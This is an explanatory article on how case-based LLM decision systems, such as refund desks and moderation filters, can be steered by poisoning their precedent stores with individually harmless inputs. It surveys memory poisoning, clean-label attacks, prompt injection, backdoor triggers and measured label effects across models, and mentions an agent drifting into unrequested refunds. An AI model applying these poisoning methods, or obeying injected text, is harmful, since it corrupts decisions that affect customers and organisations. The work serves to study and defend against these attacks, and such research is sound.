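# Manipulating systems that decide from past decisions, using inputs that each look harmless

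## How a system decides by looking up past decisions

Organisations that handle many similar requests often decide a new one by finding earlier ones like it and checking what they decided. Courts do this with precedent, and forum moderators do it with posts they have already removed or kept. Software can do the search, and developers now often pair it with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can process a request in plain words and write a decision.

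Such a system follows new practice once it is in the record, without anyone retraining the model, and its decisions tend to be consistent with earlier ones. This also exposes it to manipulation, because anyone who can shape the record can influence later decisions. People outside the organisation add to the record whenever they submit an ordinary request.

### The refund desk

A refund desk, for example, has a written policy, incoming requests and a collection of past decisions, called the case store. A precedent is a past case that the system retrieves from the store to inform a new decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses precedents that consist of a short fact sheet and a label, which is the recorded decision, either APPROVE or DENY.

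Much of the desk's work follows a set procedure. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how language models grade the work of AI agents, must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before it moves any money. If the customer is not eligible, it must escalate. Many requests raise no doubt about the rules.

Precedents matter most for close calls, which are requests that the written rules do not clearly settle and that the system sometimes approves and sometimes refuses when asked repeatedly. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a guest who has booked an apartment for five nights wants a refund because the shower turns cold after about ten minutes. The policy, paraphrased from Airbnb's, covers advertised amenities that do not work but not minor inconveniences. Asked six times without precedents, the language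 model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund three times. A human clerk would probably check what the desk did about the last similar complaint.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Computer scientists call this way of working case-based reasoning and studied it long before language models existed. The standard description is Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994). In one of its examples, a financial consultant with a difficult credit decision remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing the loan. The paper breaks the process into four steps.

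1. **Retrieve.** The system searches the store for the past case or cases most similar to the new one.
2. **Reuse.** It applies the old solution to the new problem. In simple classification this means copying: the old case's label becomes the new case's label. Other systems adapt the old solution to the differences between the two cases.
3. **Revise.** Someone or something tests the proposed solution, and the system repairs it if it failed.
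4. **Retain.** The system stores the useful parts of the experience, indexed so that later searches can find them.

General knowledge can support all four steps, weakly or strongly depending on the design. At the refund desk the written policy plays that part.

Aamodt and Plaza point out that the test in the revise step normally happens outside the system, through a teacher or the real world, and that in medicine the result may take months to appear. They write that a case can be stored in the meantime, but it must be marked as not yet evaluated. A refund desk is less likely than a hospital to discover its mistakes, because a customer who gets a refund that should have been refused has no reason to complain. Without an audit, the desk never learns that it made a mistake, and the retain step turns the mistake into a precedent.

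Current systems use nearly the same cycle. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) lists the same four phases for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps.

### How a stored case reaches the model

Most language-model systems carry out the first two steps through retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for answering factual questions. A retriever searches a collection of texts, and a generator, the language model, writes the answer using the retrieved texts. In the paper, the collection was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. Swapping the collection updated what the system could answer, with no retraining. At a refund desk, the collection is the case store, and adding one case to it can change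 the next answer.

The retriever needs a way to score how similar each stored case is to the new request. Keyword search does it by counting shared words. The usual formula is BM25, which Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, write as follows for a query $q$ and a document $d$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-df(t)+0.5}{df(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{tf(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{tf(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

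The sum runs over the words $t$ that the query and the document share. The first factor gives rare words more weight, where $N$ is the number of documents and $df(t)$ is the number that contain the word. In a store of 1,000 cases, a word found in 10 of them gets a weight of about 4.5 (with natural logarithms), and a word found in 400 gets about 0.4. So "boiler" counts for far more than "stay". The second factor grows with $tf(t,d)$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but each repetition adds less than the one before. At the common settings $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$, in a document of average length, one occurrence gives 1, two give 1.375, and the factor never exceeds 2.2. The ratio $l_d/L$ of the document's length to the average keeps long documents from scoring higher merely because they contain more words.

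Embedding search compares texts by meaning instead. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The retriever compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, $\mathbf{h}_q\cdot\mathbf{h}_d/(\lVert\mathbf{h}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_d\rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. This can match "the shower went cold" with "no hot water", which keyword search misses because the phrases share no words.

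Neither method is always better. Mori and colleagues tested how well each could find the earlier paragraphs that a given paragraph cites in decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. BM25 placed 63.63% of them among its first five results, compared with 61.28% for the best embedding model without further training. An embedding model trained further on the court's own texts beat both. According to *Hierarchical BM25* (2026), it is now standard practice to run both kinds of search and merge the results.

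After scoring, the system keeps the $k$ cases with the highest scores, the "top k", and ignores the rest. The number is small. Yao and colleagues take the top three from a store of 780 cases, so a case ranked fourth has no effect on the decision, however relevant it is. Neither of the two similarity scores has a term for whether the recorded decision was correct, who made it or how old it is. A designer who wants those things to count has to add them separately.

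The last step copies the retrieved text into the model's input. Lewis and colleagues join the retrieved passage to the question. In the refund experiments, each precedent is a fact sheet followed by a line such as "Decision: APPROVE", supplied either as the output of a lookup tool or in the prompt before the new request. The model therefore receives the policy, precedents and request as one body of text, and the reuse step happens inside the model. No explicit rule sets how much weight a precedent should have, and the measured weight differs widely between models.

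### Who writes the precedents

Case stores differ in who may add a decision to them, and a great deal of the security of the system hangs on this.

In an authoritative design, only a designated decider, such as a supervisor at the refund desk or a forum's moderators, creates precedents. The model can consult the record but cannot add to it. In a self-written design, the system stores its own decisions and later retrieves them. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent for research tasks on the web. The agent retrieves a past case, adapts it with a language model, acts, and receives a reward. It then adds the new situation $s_t$, action $a_t$ and reward $r_t$ to a growing "case bank", so the memory after step $t$ is $M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{(s_t,a_t,r_t)\}$. The language model itself never changes, and the agent learns only through changes to the record and to the rule that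 picks cases from it.

*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate design, an image filter in which the model writes its own precedents, each with a caption, a verdict and a rationale. A precedent enters the store only if its verdict matches a label that the user supplied. Otherwise, the model criticises and rewrites the caption, then tries again. The stored verdicts therefore have a human source, but the model supplies the reasoning.

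In real deployments, the distinction between authoritative and self-written stores can be unclear. If a supervisor at the refund desk approves whatever the model proposes, the store of past decisions is effectively self-written, even though it is nominally authoritative.

### What designers gain from precedents

Written policies often leave cases undecided, which is a reason to give the model past decisions as well, even if attackers can exploit them. Chen and Zhang (2025) argue in *Case Law Grounding* that guidelines use imprecise language, that people interpret them differently, and that communities hold norms they never write down. Precedents supply some of this missing information, and they also help when there are many policies. In the image-filter tests of Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.584 with the definitions of all eleven content policies in the prompt, and 0.726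 with retrieved precedents. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a filter misses bad images and when it flags good ones. The users in that test had supplied only 16 labelled images per policy.

Chen and Zhang ran the most direct comparison of rules with cases. Their method retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one by embedding similarity, and a person or a language model marks each as an applicable precedent or not. The system then takes the most common decision among the applicable cases, using the closest case to break a tie. The precedents are binding because the person or model chooses which ones apply but does not choose the outcome. In the other condition, the person or model decided using the community's written guidelines and no cases.

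The study covered two tasks. In the first, 35 users of three Reddit communities, r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the second, 60 participants rated the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. They were split into two groups: people who had often seen toxic posts without being a target, and people who had also been targets. In four of the five groups, people were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate with cases than with rules. For gpt-4-turbo-preview, an OpenAI model now several generations old, the gain in the same four groups was 20.8 to 32.9 points. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, neither difference was statistically significant.

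It mattered that the precedents were binding. The human participants also gave a free verdict after looking through the cases, and in the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not detectably better than decisions made from the rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free verdicts did better than decisions made from the rules by 20 points.

These effects are large, but the study was small. The human result for r/Coronavirus, for instance, comes from a single batch of ten comments. A more basic limit is that "accuracy" on the Reddit task meant agreement with the moderators' actual decisions, so the system would have scored just as well with a store full of consistently unfair removals. When precedents are binding, the system decides by counting the stored labels of the selected cases, so each wrong label among them adds a wrong vote.

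Most real desks would use rules and cases together. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) measures what past cases add when a model already has the rules. It tests two models, Jev and Laya, which take in ordinary text but return a fixed type of answer, such as a choice from a list. The model has to name the rule that a post breaks or answer that it breaks none. It always has the complete list of rules, and in one of the two conditions it also has the five most similar past posts with their decisions. The posts come from two datasets, PluRule, which contains Reddit comments, and HateModerate, which contains sentences judged under 41 Facebook hate-speech policies.

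| Share of exactly correct answers (%) | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule, published test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| HateModerate | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. The middle figure looks less impressive given that half the PluRule comments break no rule, so a system that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50. Laya gained on HateModerate from a very low base, but its scores hardly changed elsewhere. On one further test, precedents made Laya clearly worse at telling offensive tweets from harmless ones. The benefit therefore depends on the model. Where it appears, it is large enough to explain why people build these systems, even though Mazzoni and Failla warn that retrieved precedents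 may reproduce past inconsistency or bias.

### Where outsiders touch the record

An outsider has no login to the case store and normally does not need one, because the desk's ordinary business offers three ways in.

The simplest way is to submit a request. The customer's description of the problem supplies much of the fact sheet that the desk will later store. Its wording also affects which future requests the case will resemble, and so when the system will retrieve it. A customer can also choose what to ask about, when, and how often.

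The facts of a case also come from supporting documents, such as receipts, photographs, repair reports and letters from a courier, and the desk can verify only some of them.

A system that learns from results can also use feedback, meaning ratings, complaints and thank-you notes, in place of the revise step, since feedback is often the only sign of whether a decision worked. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent that goes wrong this way without an attacker. Its memory links refunds with happy customers, so it starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for. Anyone who leaves ratings to influence the agent could push it in the same direction.

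How useful these routes are to an adversary depends on who writes the precedents. With an authoritative decider, the outsider supplies facts and picks the questions, but someone else sets the label. In a self-written store, the outsider's request prompts a decision and the system saves its own answer, which it can retrieve for the next customer before anyone has reviewed the case.

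## What it means for every input to be harmless on its own

An outsider can use these routes without submitting anything that looks wrong. An input is individually benign if a competent reviewer, seeing it alone, would have no reason to reject it. The reviewer can see the submission, its attachments and the written policy, but not the rest of the case store or later requests. Submissions can pass this test for different reasons, and a defence that works against false claims may be useless against true ones.

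### Four kinds of harmless input

The hardest input to object to is a true case that the desk decided correctly. Suppose three guests ask for refunds: one because the shower head sprays slightly to one side, one whose party emptied the tank by leaving the hot tap running for an hour, and one who complained three weeks after checkout with no evidence. The policy covers none of them, and the desk refuses all three. When Yao and colleagues placed three such refusals next to the request about the shower that turns cold after ten minutes, DeepSeek's approvals fell from three in six to none. That is only six decisions, but every fact and label in the precedents was correct. Someone who wanted requests like the cold-shower one refused would only have to get cases like these retrieved.

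A true case can also lead a model to infer too broad a rule. A guest reports a broken boiler five days after discovering it, two days past the policy's 72-hour limit, because she was in hospital. The supervisor rightly makes an exception. If the stored fact sheet records the late report and the approval but barely mentions the hospital, a model may later treat the case as evidence that the deadline is flexible and approve a late report from a guest who was just slow to send it.

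Some inputs mislead only when combined with others. For example, one guest mentions that a plumber visited the building in March, and another, in a different flat, reports a cold shower that same month. Neither statement shows that the boiler failed, but a model that retrieves both may conclude that it did and refund a third guest who says only that the flat felt chilly. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, produced this effect with news posts. In one example, posts reported that a police officer was present at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which no post established. Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted the false or unproven claim more than 65% of the time.

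Fragments can also be plausible but untrue. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, describes an attacker who mentions on separate occasions that a company has two environments for running its software, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain web address. The attacker owns that address. An engineer who looked it up would reject that message, but checking the posts that Hu and colleagues used would not help, because they were true.

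The last kind is a false statement that contains no instruction. For example, a guest writes that the host promised a full refund over the phone, when the host did not. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted such statements in an assistant's memory, for instance that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the real number is 20. Such an input is harmless only in form. It belongs here because a reviewer who sees it alone has no evidence that it is false, though a call to the host might settle the matter.

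### OWASP's definition

The non-profit OWASP publishes widely used lists of software security risks. The sixth entry in its list for AI agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025), is "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, describes this risk as "when poisoned context or memory steers an agent's future behaviour". Attackers put "forged or misleading content" into an agent's working context or long-term memory, and the agent treats it as true in later tasks. In the slides' example, Google's assistant Gemini stores planted text and gives wrong answers weeks later.

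"Forged" fits the invented phone call, and "misleading" can stretch to cover the boiler fragments and perhaps the hospital exception. A true complaint that the desk correctly refused is neither forged nor misleading, so OWASP's wording does not clearly cover an adversary who only chooses which true things enter the record. An earlier draft of the entry, *ASI06*, has a customer-service scenario close to the refund desk, but its attacker also uses false statements, planting incorrect refund policies in a shared memory.

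MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in another catalogue of attacks on AI, is broader. It covers any attempt by an adversary to influence a model's answers or actions by manipulating the context it uses. Choosing true cases would count, since the definition depends on the adversary's aim and not on whether the content is bad. The entry lists narrower methods: having the model add instructions or preferences to its memory, or relying on earlier messages in a conversation.

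### Prompt injection, hidden triggers and honest mistakes

Prompt injection is text meant to give the model orders, such as to ignore its earlier instructions. OWASP ranks it first among the risks to language-model applications in 2026 and lists data and model poisoning separately, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Karunanidhi points out that an injected order is detectable because it is recognisable as an imperative addressed to the model, but the false playlist count contains no imperative.

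An injection can arrive through an ordinary-looking workflow. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a code repository, let the agent help and approved the installation of some missing packages. A malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and influenced later sessions. Every step was routine, but a reviewer who found the payload would have had good reason to reject it.

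A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular signal appears. In an example from OWASP's draft, a trigger phrase activates a secret instruction stored in memory. Usually, the adversary must also get the signal into the later input. A manipulated case store needs no signal, so the request that goes wrong can come from a customer who has never heard of the adversary and who describes a real problem in their own words.

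The distinction is less sharp for what Gao and colleagues call dormant records, which take effect when some natural condition arises, such as the end of the month, so the adversary doesn't need to trigger them. But their example is a rule to copy a monthly financial report to a certain address, and a careful reviewer would at least ask whose address it was.

Honest errors can leave the same record as an attack. Yao and colleagues note that the wrong labels they study "need no attacker", since a tired clerk can approve the wrong refund. OWASP's draft includes "cognitive drift", in which an agent's memory gradually becomes less accurate through blurred summaries, stale entries and agents that confirm one another's mistakes. An adversary's cases all push towards the outcome the adversary wants, while many honest errors partly cancel out. This difference does not reliably distinguish attacks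 from honest errors, because a clerk who misunderstands one rule will make the same mistake every time.

### Clean-label poisoning

Researchers studied harmless-looking poison in image classifiers before anyone worried about the memories of language models. In clean-label poisoning, every example the adversary adds carries its correct label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the term for attacks in which an expert would agree with the label on each added image. They wanted a classifier to misjudge one chosen image, the target $\mathbf{t}$, without getting noticeably worse at anything else. The adversary starts from a base image $\mathbf{b}$ of another class and computes a poison image

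$$\mathbf{p}=\underset{\mathbf{x}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lVert f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{t})\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f$ gives the numbers the network computes from an image just before choosing a class. The first term moves the poison's numbers closer to the target's. The second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the poison's pixels close to the base image's, so that a person sees an ordinary picture of a dog and labels it "dog". When the network retrains, it learns to classify the region around the poison's numbers as "dog", and the numbers for the target, an unaltered picture of a fish, fall in the same region.

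The test retrained only the last layer of a network that could already recognise images, using 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. One poison image was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2%. The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, a single poison image did not work, because retraining changed the earlier layers so that they grouped the poison with its own class again. About 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, succeeded up to 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later extended clean-label attacks to networks trained from scratch.

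At the refund desk, too, the adversary does not control the labels, and the later input is unaltered. Shafahi and colleagues had already noticed how little access such an attack requires. A retailer who wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor could contribute training data by emailing the company's employees.

But their adversary needed to know the network's parameters and had to compute invisible changes to an image, which a forensic check might find. An adversary needs less to manipulate a case store. A customer who wants a case to be retrieved alongside a future complaint about cold showers can complain about a cold shower. The desk doesn't have to retrain anything for this to work, and the text contains no hidden alteration to find.

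### The argument against screening one item at a time

Gao and colleagues argue that a filter that checks information before it is stored must either let through the plausible pieces of an attack or block harmless information.

1. A screen judges each input by its content.
2. The harm depends on the other records and on a later request.
3. Honest users submit the same inputs.

So a screen that stops the attack also stops honest users.

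The conclusion can be made exact. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a screen rejects submission $x$, when $x$ is all it sees. If the adversary's submissions follow a distribution $A$ and honest ones follow $H$, then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[s(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}[s(x)]\,\right|\le d_{TV}(A,H)$$

The left side is the gap between the two rejection rates. The right side, the total variation distance, is 0 when both groups send the same mix of submissions and 1 when the two mixes do not overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a screen that stops 60% of the adversary's submissions must also stop at least 50% of the honest ones. The premise about honest users can therefore hold partially, and the argument weakens as the two mixes become less similar.

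Many screens judge only content. According to *OWASP ASI06*, a page from the software vendor Vectorize, OWASP's own tool for protecting agent memory checks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, unusual size, and tampering with stored records. None of these checks helps establish whether a guest's shower was cold. Karunanidhi's screen was good at catching injected instructions but refused none of 360 false memories.

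However, a desk can look beyond the submission by checking the booking, tracking the parcel or ringing the host. Karunanidhi likewise claims only that telling false statements from true ones generally takes evidence from outside the text. Such evidence can expose the invented phone call, but it doesn't help against the three correctly refused complaints, because an investigation would only confirm them.

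A screen can also take existing records into account when it checks a new input. The write-time defences that Gao and colleagues tested could use a summary of the agent's memory and a label for the new item's source. Such a screen doesn't assess each input on its own, so the argument as stated doesn't apply to it. It may detect that a new record completes a suspicious set, but the early fragments arrive before enough of the set exists to detect, and the screen still has no access to the later request.

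The harm from an attack split into fragments across several records depends on those records being combined and on a later request, which also makes the attack harder to carry out. When Gao and colleagues reviewed candidate cases for their benchmark, these attacks needed the most repair because the fragments often failed to produce the intended error together. Only 253 of the final 1,227 cases are of this type. A false statement depends less on other records, since it can do harm as soon as someone asks a relevant question.

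This dependence is also a reason to check records after they are stored, because a check at retrieval or later can use both the request and the combination of records retrieved. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act when the agent stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision.

At a refund desk, honest users often submit the same inputs as manipulators. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a screen in which a language model checks retrieved memories for embedded instructions and "unverifiable external claims", taking into account how trusted the source is. "The host told me on the phone" is one such claim, and honest guests make it all the time.

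Screens aimed only at injected instructions already flag harmless text. Two of the detectors that Karunanidhi tested flagged 42.8% of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, compared with about 4% of ordinary text. A desk that looked only at its overall error rate could miss this, because the errors affect few customers. It could keep every complaint about hot water out of the record with little effect on its total traffic, but it would then have no precedents for guests with cold showers.

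Keeping an honest guest's case out of the store does less harm than "stopping honest users" suggests. The desk can still pay the refund without saving the case as a precedent. The guest then loses nothing that day, though the desk does lose information.

The premise fails when the adversary's volume or timing is unusual. Forty hot-water complaints in a week from new accounts do not look like honest traffic, even if each complaint does on its own. OWASP's draft recommends watching for abnormal update frequencies, and one of its scenarios has an attacker repeat a false flight price until it fills an assistant's memory. But a screen that checks one complaint at a time cannot detect an unusual frequency. The adversary can also slow down, or spread the complaints over many accounts, as Hu and colleagues did with their posts.

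### Whether manipulation needs intent

In ordinary use, "manipulation" implies that someone wants to influence later decisions and either means them to go wrong or does not care if they do. Campaign groups openly aim to shape later court rulings by choosing sympathetic plaintiffs for test cases, and few people call that manipulation. Hu and colleagues compare their attack to paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, and a person who misleads others by accident is not paltering.

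Intent is hard to find in the inputs themselves. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) proposes a defence in which a second model reads the evidence and infers any deceptive intent behind it before the main model processes it. This is reasonable for fabricated evidence, which someone has built to persuade. But a true complaint that an honest guest could have written word for word contains little from which to infer deceptive intent.

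The effect on the model also doesn't reveal whether anyone intended to manipulate it. Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. They found that models responded in similar ways whether or not an adversary had selected the evidence, and even when the evidence did support the conclusion.

Suppose a travel forum spreads the word that complaints about hot water succeed, and forty guests with lukewarm showers truthfully complain that week. The store then holds the same cases as if a rival of one landlord had organised the complaints. If later refunds become too generous, the desk has to correct the record either way. It can do so without knowing whether anyone organised the complaints, but it needs to know that before it closes anyone's account.

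## How far a retrieved decision moves the next one

A wrong or misleading record can do more damage when the model follows it closely. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured how closely models follow past cases by showing them the same cases with one part changed at a time.

### Changing labels and facts separately

Yao and colleagues took nine public policies, including ones from Airbnb, Steam, eBay and the US tax authority, and paraphrased each into five or six numbered criteria. They wrote 310 requests with help from an AI assistant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without precedents, and they used the 65 that it approved one, two or three times as test cases.

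For each of these close calls, they wrote six near-copies with a few facts changed, three that should be approved under the policy and three that should be denied. Human annotators, working from the policy alone, reached the intended answer on all 70 near-copies they checked. The policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 original requests the annotators judged.

For one of the requests, the cold-shower complaint, the denial-side copies are the three weak claims described earlier, such as the shower head that sprays sideways. In the approval-side copies, the host cancelled the day before check-in, the flat had no hot water at all in winter, or the flat had no running water.

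| Precedents shown with the cold-shower request | Approvals in 6 decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Denial-side facts, labelled DENY | 0 |
| Denial-side facts, labelled APPROVE | 6 |
| Denial-side facts, no labels | 6 |
| Approval-side facts, no labels | 0 |

Changing the labels on the same three cases took DeepSeek from refusing every time to approving every time. In the last two rows, the cases had no decisions attached, yet DeepSeek approved every time when shown three weak claims and refused every time when shown three strong ones. In one of its written reasons alongside the weak claims, DeepSeek treated the hot water as a listed amenity that did not work, whereas alongside the strong claims it called the same shower a "minor inconvenience".

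To measure both effects across all the requests, let $a(f,\ell)$ be the approval rate when the precedents have facts $f$ and label $\ell$. The label effect $L$ is the change in approval when the labels go from DENY to APPROVE and the facts stay the same, averaged over the two sets of facts. The facts contrast $F$ is the change when approval-side cases replace denial-side cases and neither set has labels:

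$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(a(\text{appr},\text{APPROVE})-a(\text{appr},\text{DENY})\big)+\big(a(\text{den},\text{APPROVE})-a(\text{den},\text{DENY})\big)\Big]$$

$$F=a(\text{appr},\text{none})-a(\text{den},\text{none})$$

Both are in percentage points. A positive $L$ means decisions follow the labels. A negative $F$ means strong past claims make the model less likely to approve the new one. For the cold shower, $F$ is 0 − 100 = −100 points, the lowest possible value.

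### Which models follow the labels

These were DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests, with 390 decisions behind each figure:

| Facts of the precedents | Labelled DENY | No labels | Labelled APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-side | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Denial-side | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

The label effect is 39.1 points (95% interval 28.7 to 49.0), the average of the differences 40.0 − 6.4 and 76.7 − 32.1. It was positive under all nine policies. If the labels had no effect and each policy's result were equally likely to be positive or negative, all nine would have the same sign once in 256 times.

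The same table shows that wrongly labelled precedents move decisions far more than correctly labelled ones. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time. Correctly labelled approvals lowered this to 40.0% and correctly labelled denials to 32.1%, a gap of only 8 points, because the labels and the facts pushed in opposite directions. When the labels were wrong, both pushed the same way, and the gap was 70 points. Someone who wants refunds would therefore gain most from weak claims that the desk wrongly approved, while someone who wants refusals needs only correct records of either kind, so it matters who chooses the cases that get decided.

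Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to a small, a medium and a large model from each of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, called "same-rule", which change only the facts relevant to the disputed criterion. In the original set, a strong case often wins on a separate ground, such as the host's cancellation. In the table below, a dagger marks an effect whose 95% interval includes zero.

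| Model | $L$, original | $L$, same-rule | $F$, original | $F$, same-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1† |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4† | −3.6† | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8† | +2.3† | −12.8 | −25.1 |
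| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1† | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models follow the labels. The study detected no positive label effect in Opus, Terra or Sol, and Sol moved away from the labels with the same-rule copies. With the original copies, the intervals for Opus and Sol end at 0.0 and +1.9 points, which leaves little room for a positive effect, but Terra's reaches +10.8, which leaves more.

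Labels can also influence a particular customer's case even when their average effect is near zero. With the same-rule copies, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20.

The requests may have been easier for the large models, since they were selected for the test because DeepSeek was undecided on them. Without precedents, Sol gave the annotators' consensus answer in 94.9% of its decisions. But that difference in difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because unlabelled facts moved Sol's decisions by 27 and 41 points on the same 65 requests.

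Human deciders don't always follow precedent either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the supplied precedent supported it, and significantly less often when the precedent opposed it. The judges did not significantly follow the precedent, but they were harder on an unsympathetic defendant. If this carries over to a refund desk, replacing a clerk with a model could make past decisions more influential and sympathetic stories less so. The comparison is loose, because the precedent was a real appeal ruling on the disputed point of law, which gave good reason to follow it, and because 31 judges are a small sample.

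### Why strong past cases lower approval

The facts contrast is negative in all six Claude and GPT models, with both sets of copies. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations.

The first is discriminative inference, in which the model compares the request with the strong cases and identifies what it lacks. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a working amenity when compared with none. The comparison may be sensible, but the model can treat the difference as decisive even when it isn't decisive under the policy. The alternative is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard applied to every later request, much as an examiner might mark an average essay down after reading three excellent ones.

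The data do not settle which explanation is right. DeepSeek's facts contrast was nearly the same on requests the annotators would approve (−24.6 points) and on those they would deny (−25.0). In five of the six Claude and GPT models, the contrast was larger with the same-rule copies, where the difference lies exactly on the disputed point. This fits discriminative inference, but raising the bar on that criterion alone would produce the same pattern.

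An older experiment points towards contrast bias. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to score batches of search results for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The later results in each batch all had a true score of 2, and the earlier ones were either all 3s or all 0s. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models scored the same later results lower after 3s than after 0s. The larger Llama 2 did so only in the shortest batches, and the effect was slightly reversed in the longest ones. The models were scoring relevance rather than deciding whether to approve a claim, but the direction is the same as in the refund tests.

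Whichever explanation is right, a desk can't make its precedents neutral by hiding the recorded decisions. Sol agreed with the annotators less often when shown unlabelled cases than when shown none. This held for every set of copies, whichever side the facts favoured.

### What weakens the label effect

Telling the model to discount the labels only partly reduces their effect. Yao and colleagues tried two additions to DeepSeek's standing instructions. Warning it that past decisions might be recorded wrongly and that it should decide by the written criteria lowered the label effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all lowered the effect to 29.1. The blunter instruction seems to have reduced the effect less, although the uncertainty ranges of the two reductions overlap.

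*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results, in models that grade text and can see an earlier grade for the same item. In one test, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance classes. The researchers took messages it had classified correctly on its own and attached a wrong earlier label and a note that the item was a revision. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label for 17 of 167 messages (10.18%). A warning to disregard the earlier label cut the average loss of accuracy from 7.76 points to zero. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, an earlier low score lowered its own score by 0.43 without the warning and 0.46 with it. A desk that relies on such a warning needs to test it on its own task.

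Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably reduce the effect either. On a separate set of six invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason in writing before it answered reduced the label effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. In the summary-scoring test of Kapetanovic and colleagues, asking for an analysis of each criterion first increased the effect of the earlier score by about half.

The similarity of the retrieved cases to the request matters far more than wording. Yao and colleagues replaced each request's near-copies with those written for another request under the same policy, so a complaint about a cold shower might appear next to cases about a different rental problem. DeepSeek's label effect fell from 39.6 to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The facts contrast weakened much less, from −30.3 to −16.7. The desk's decision in an unrelated case has little effect on DeepSeek's judgement,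 but the facts of that case still affect it.

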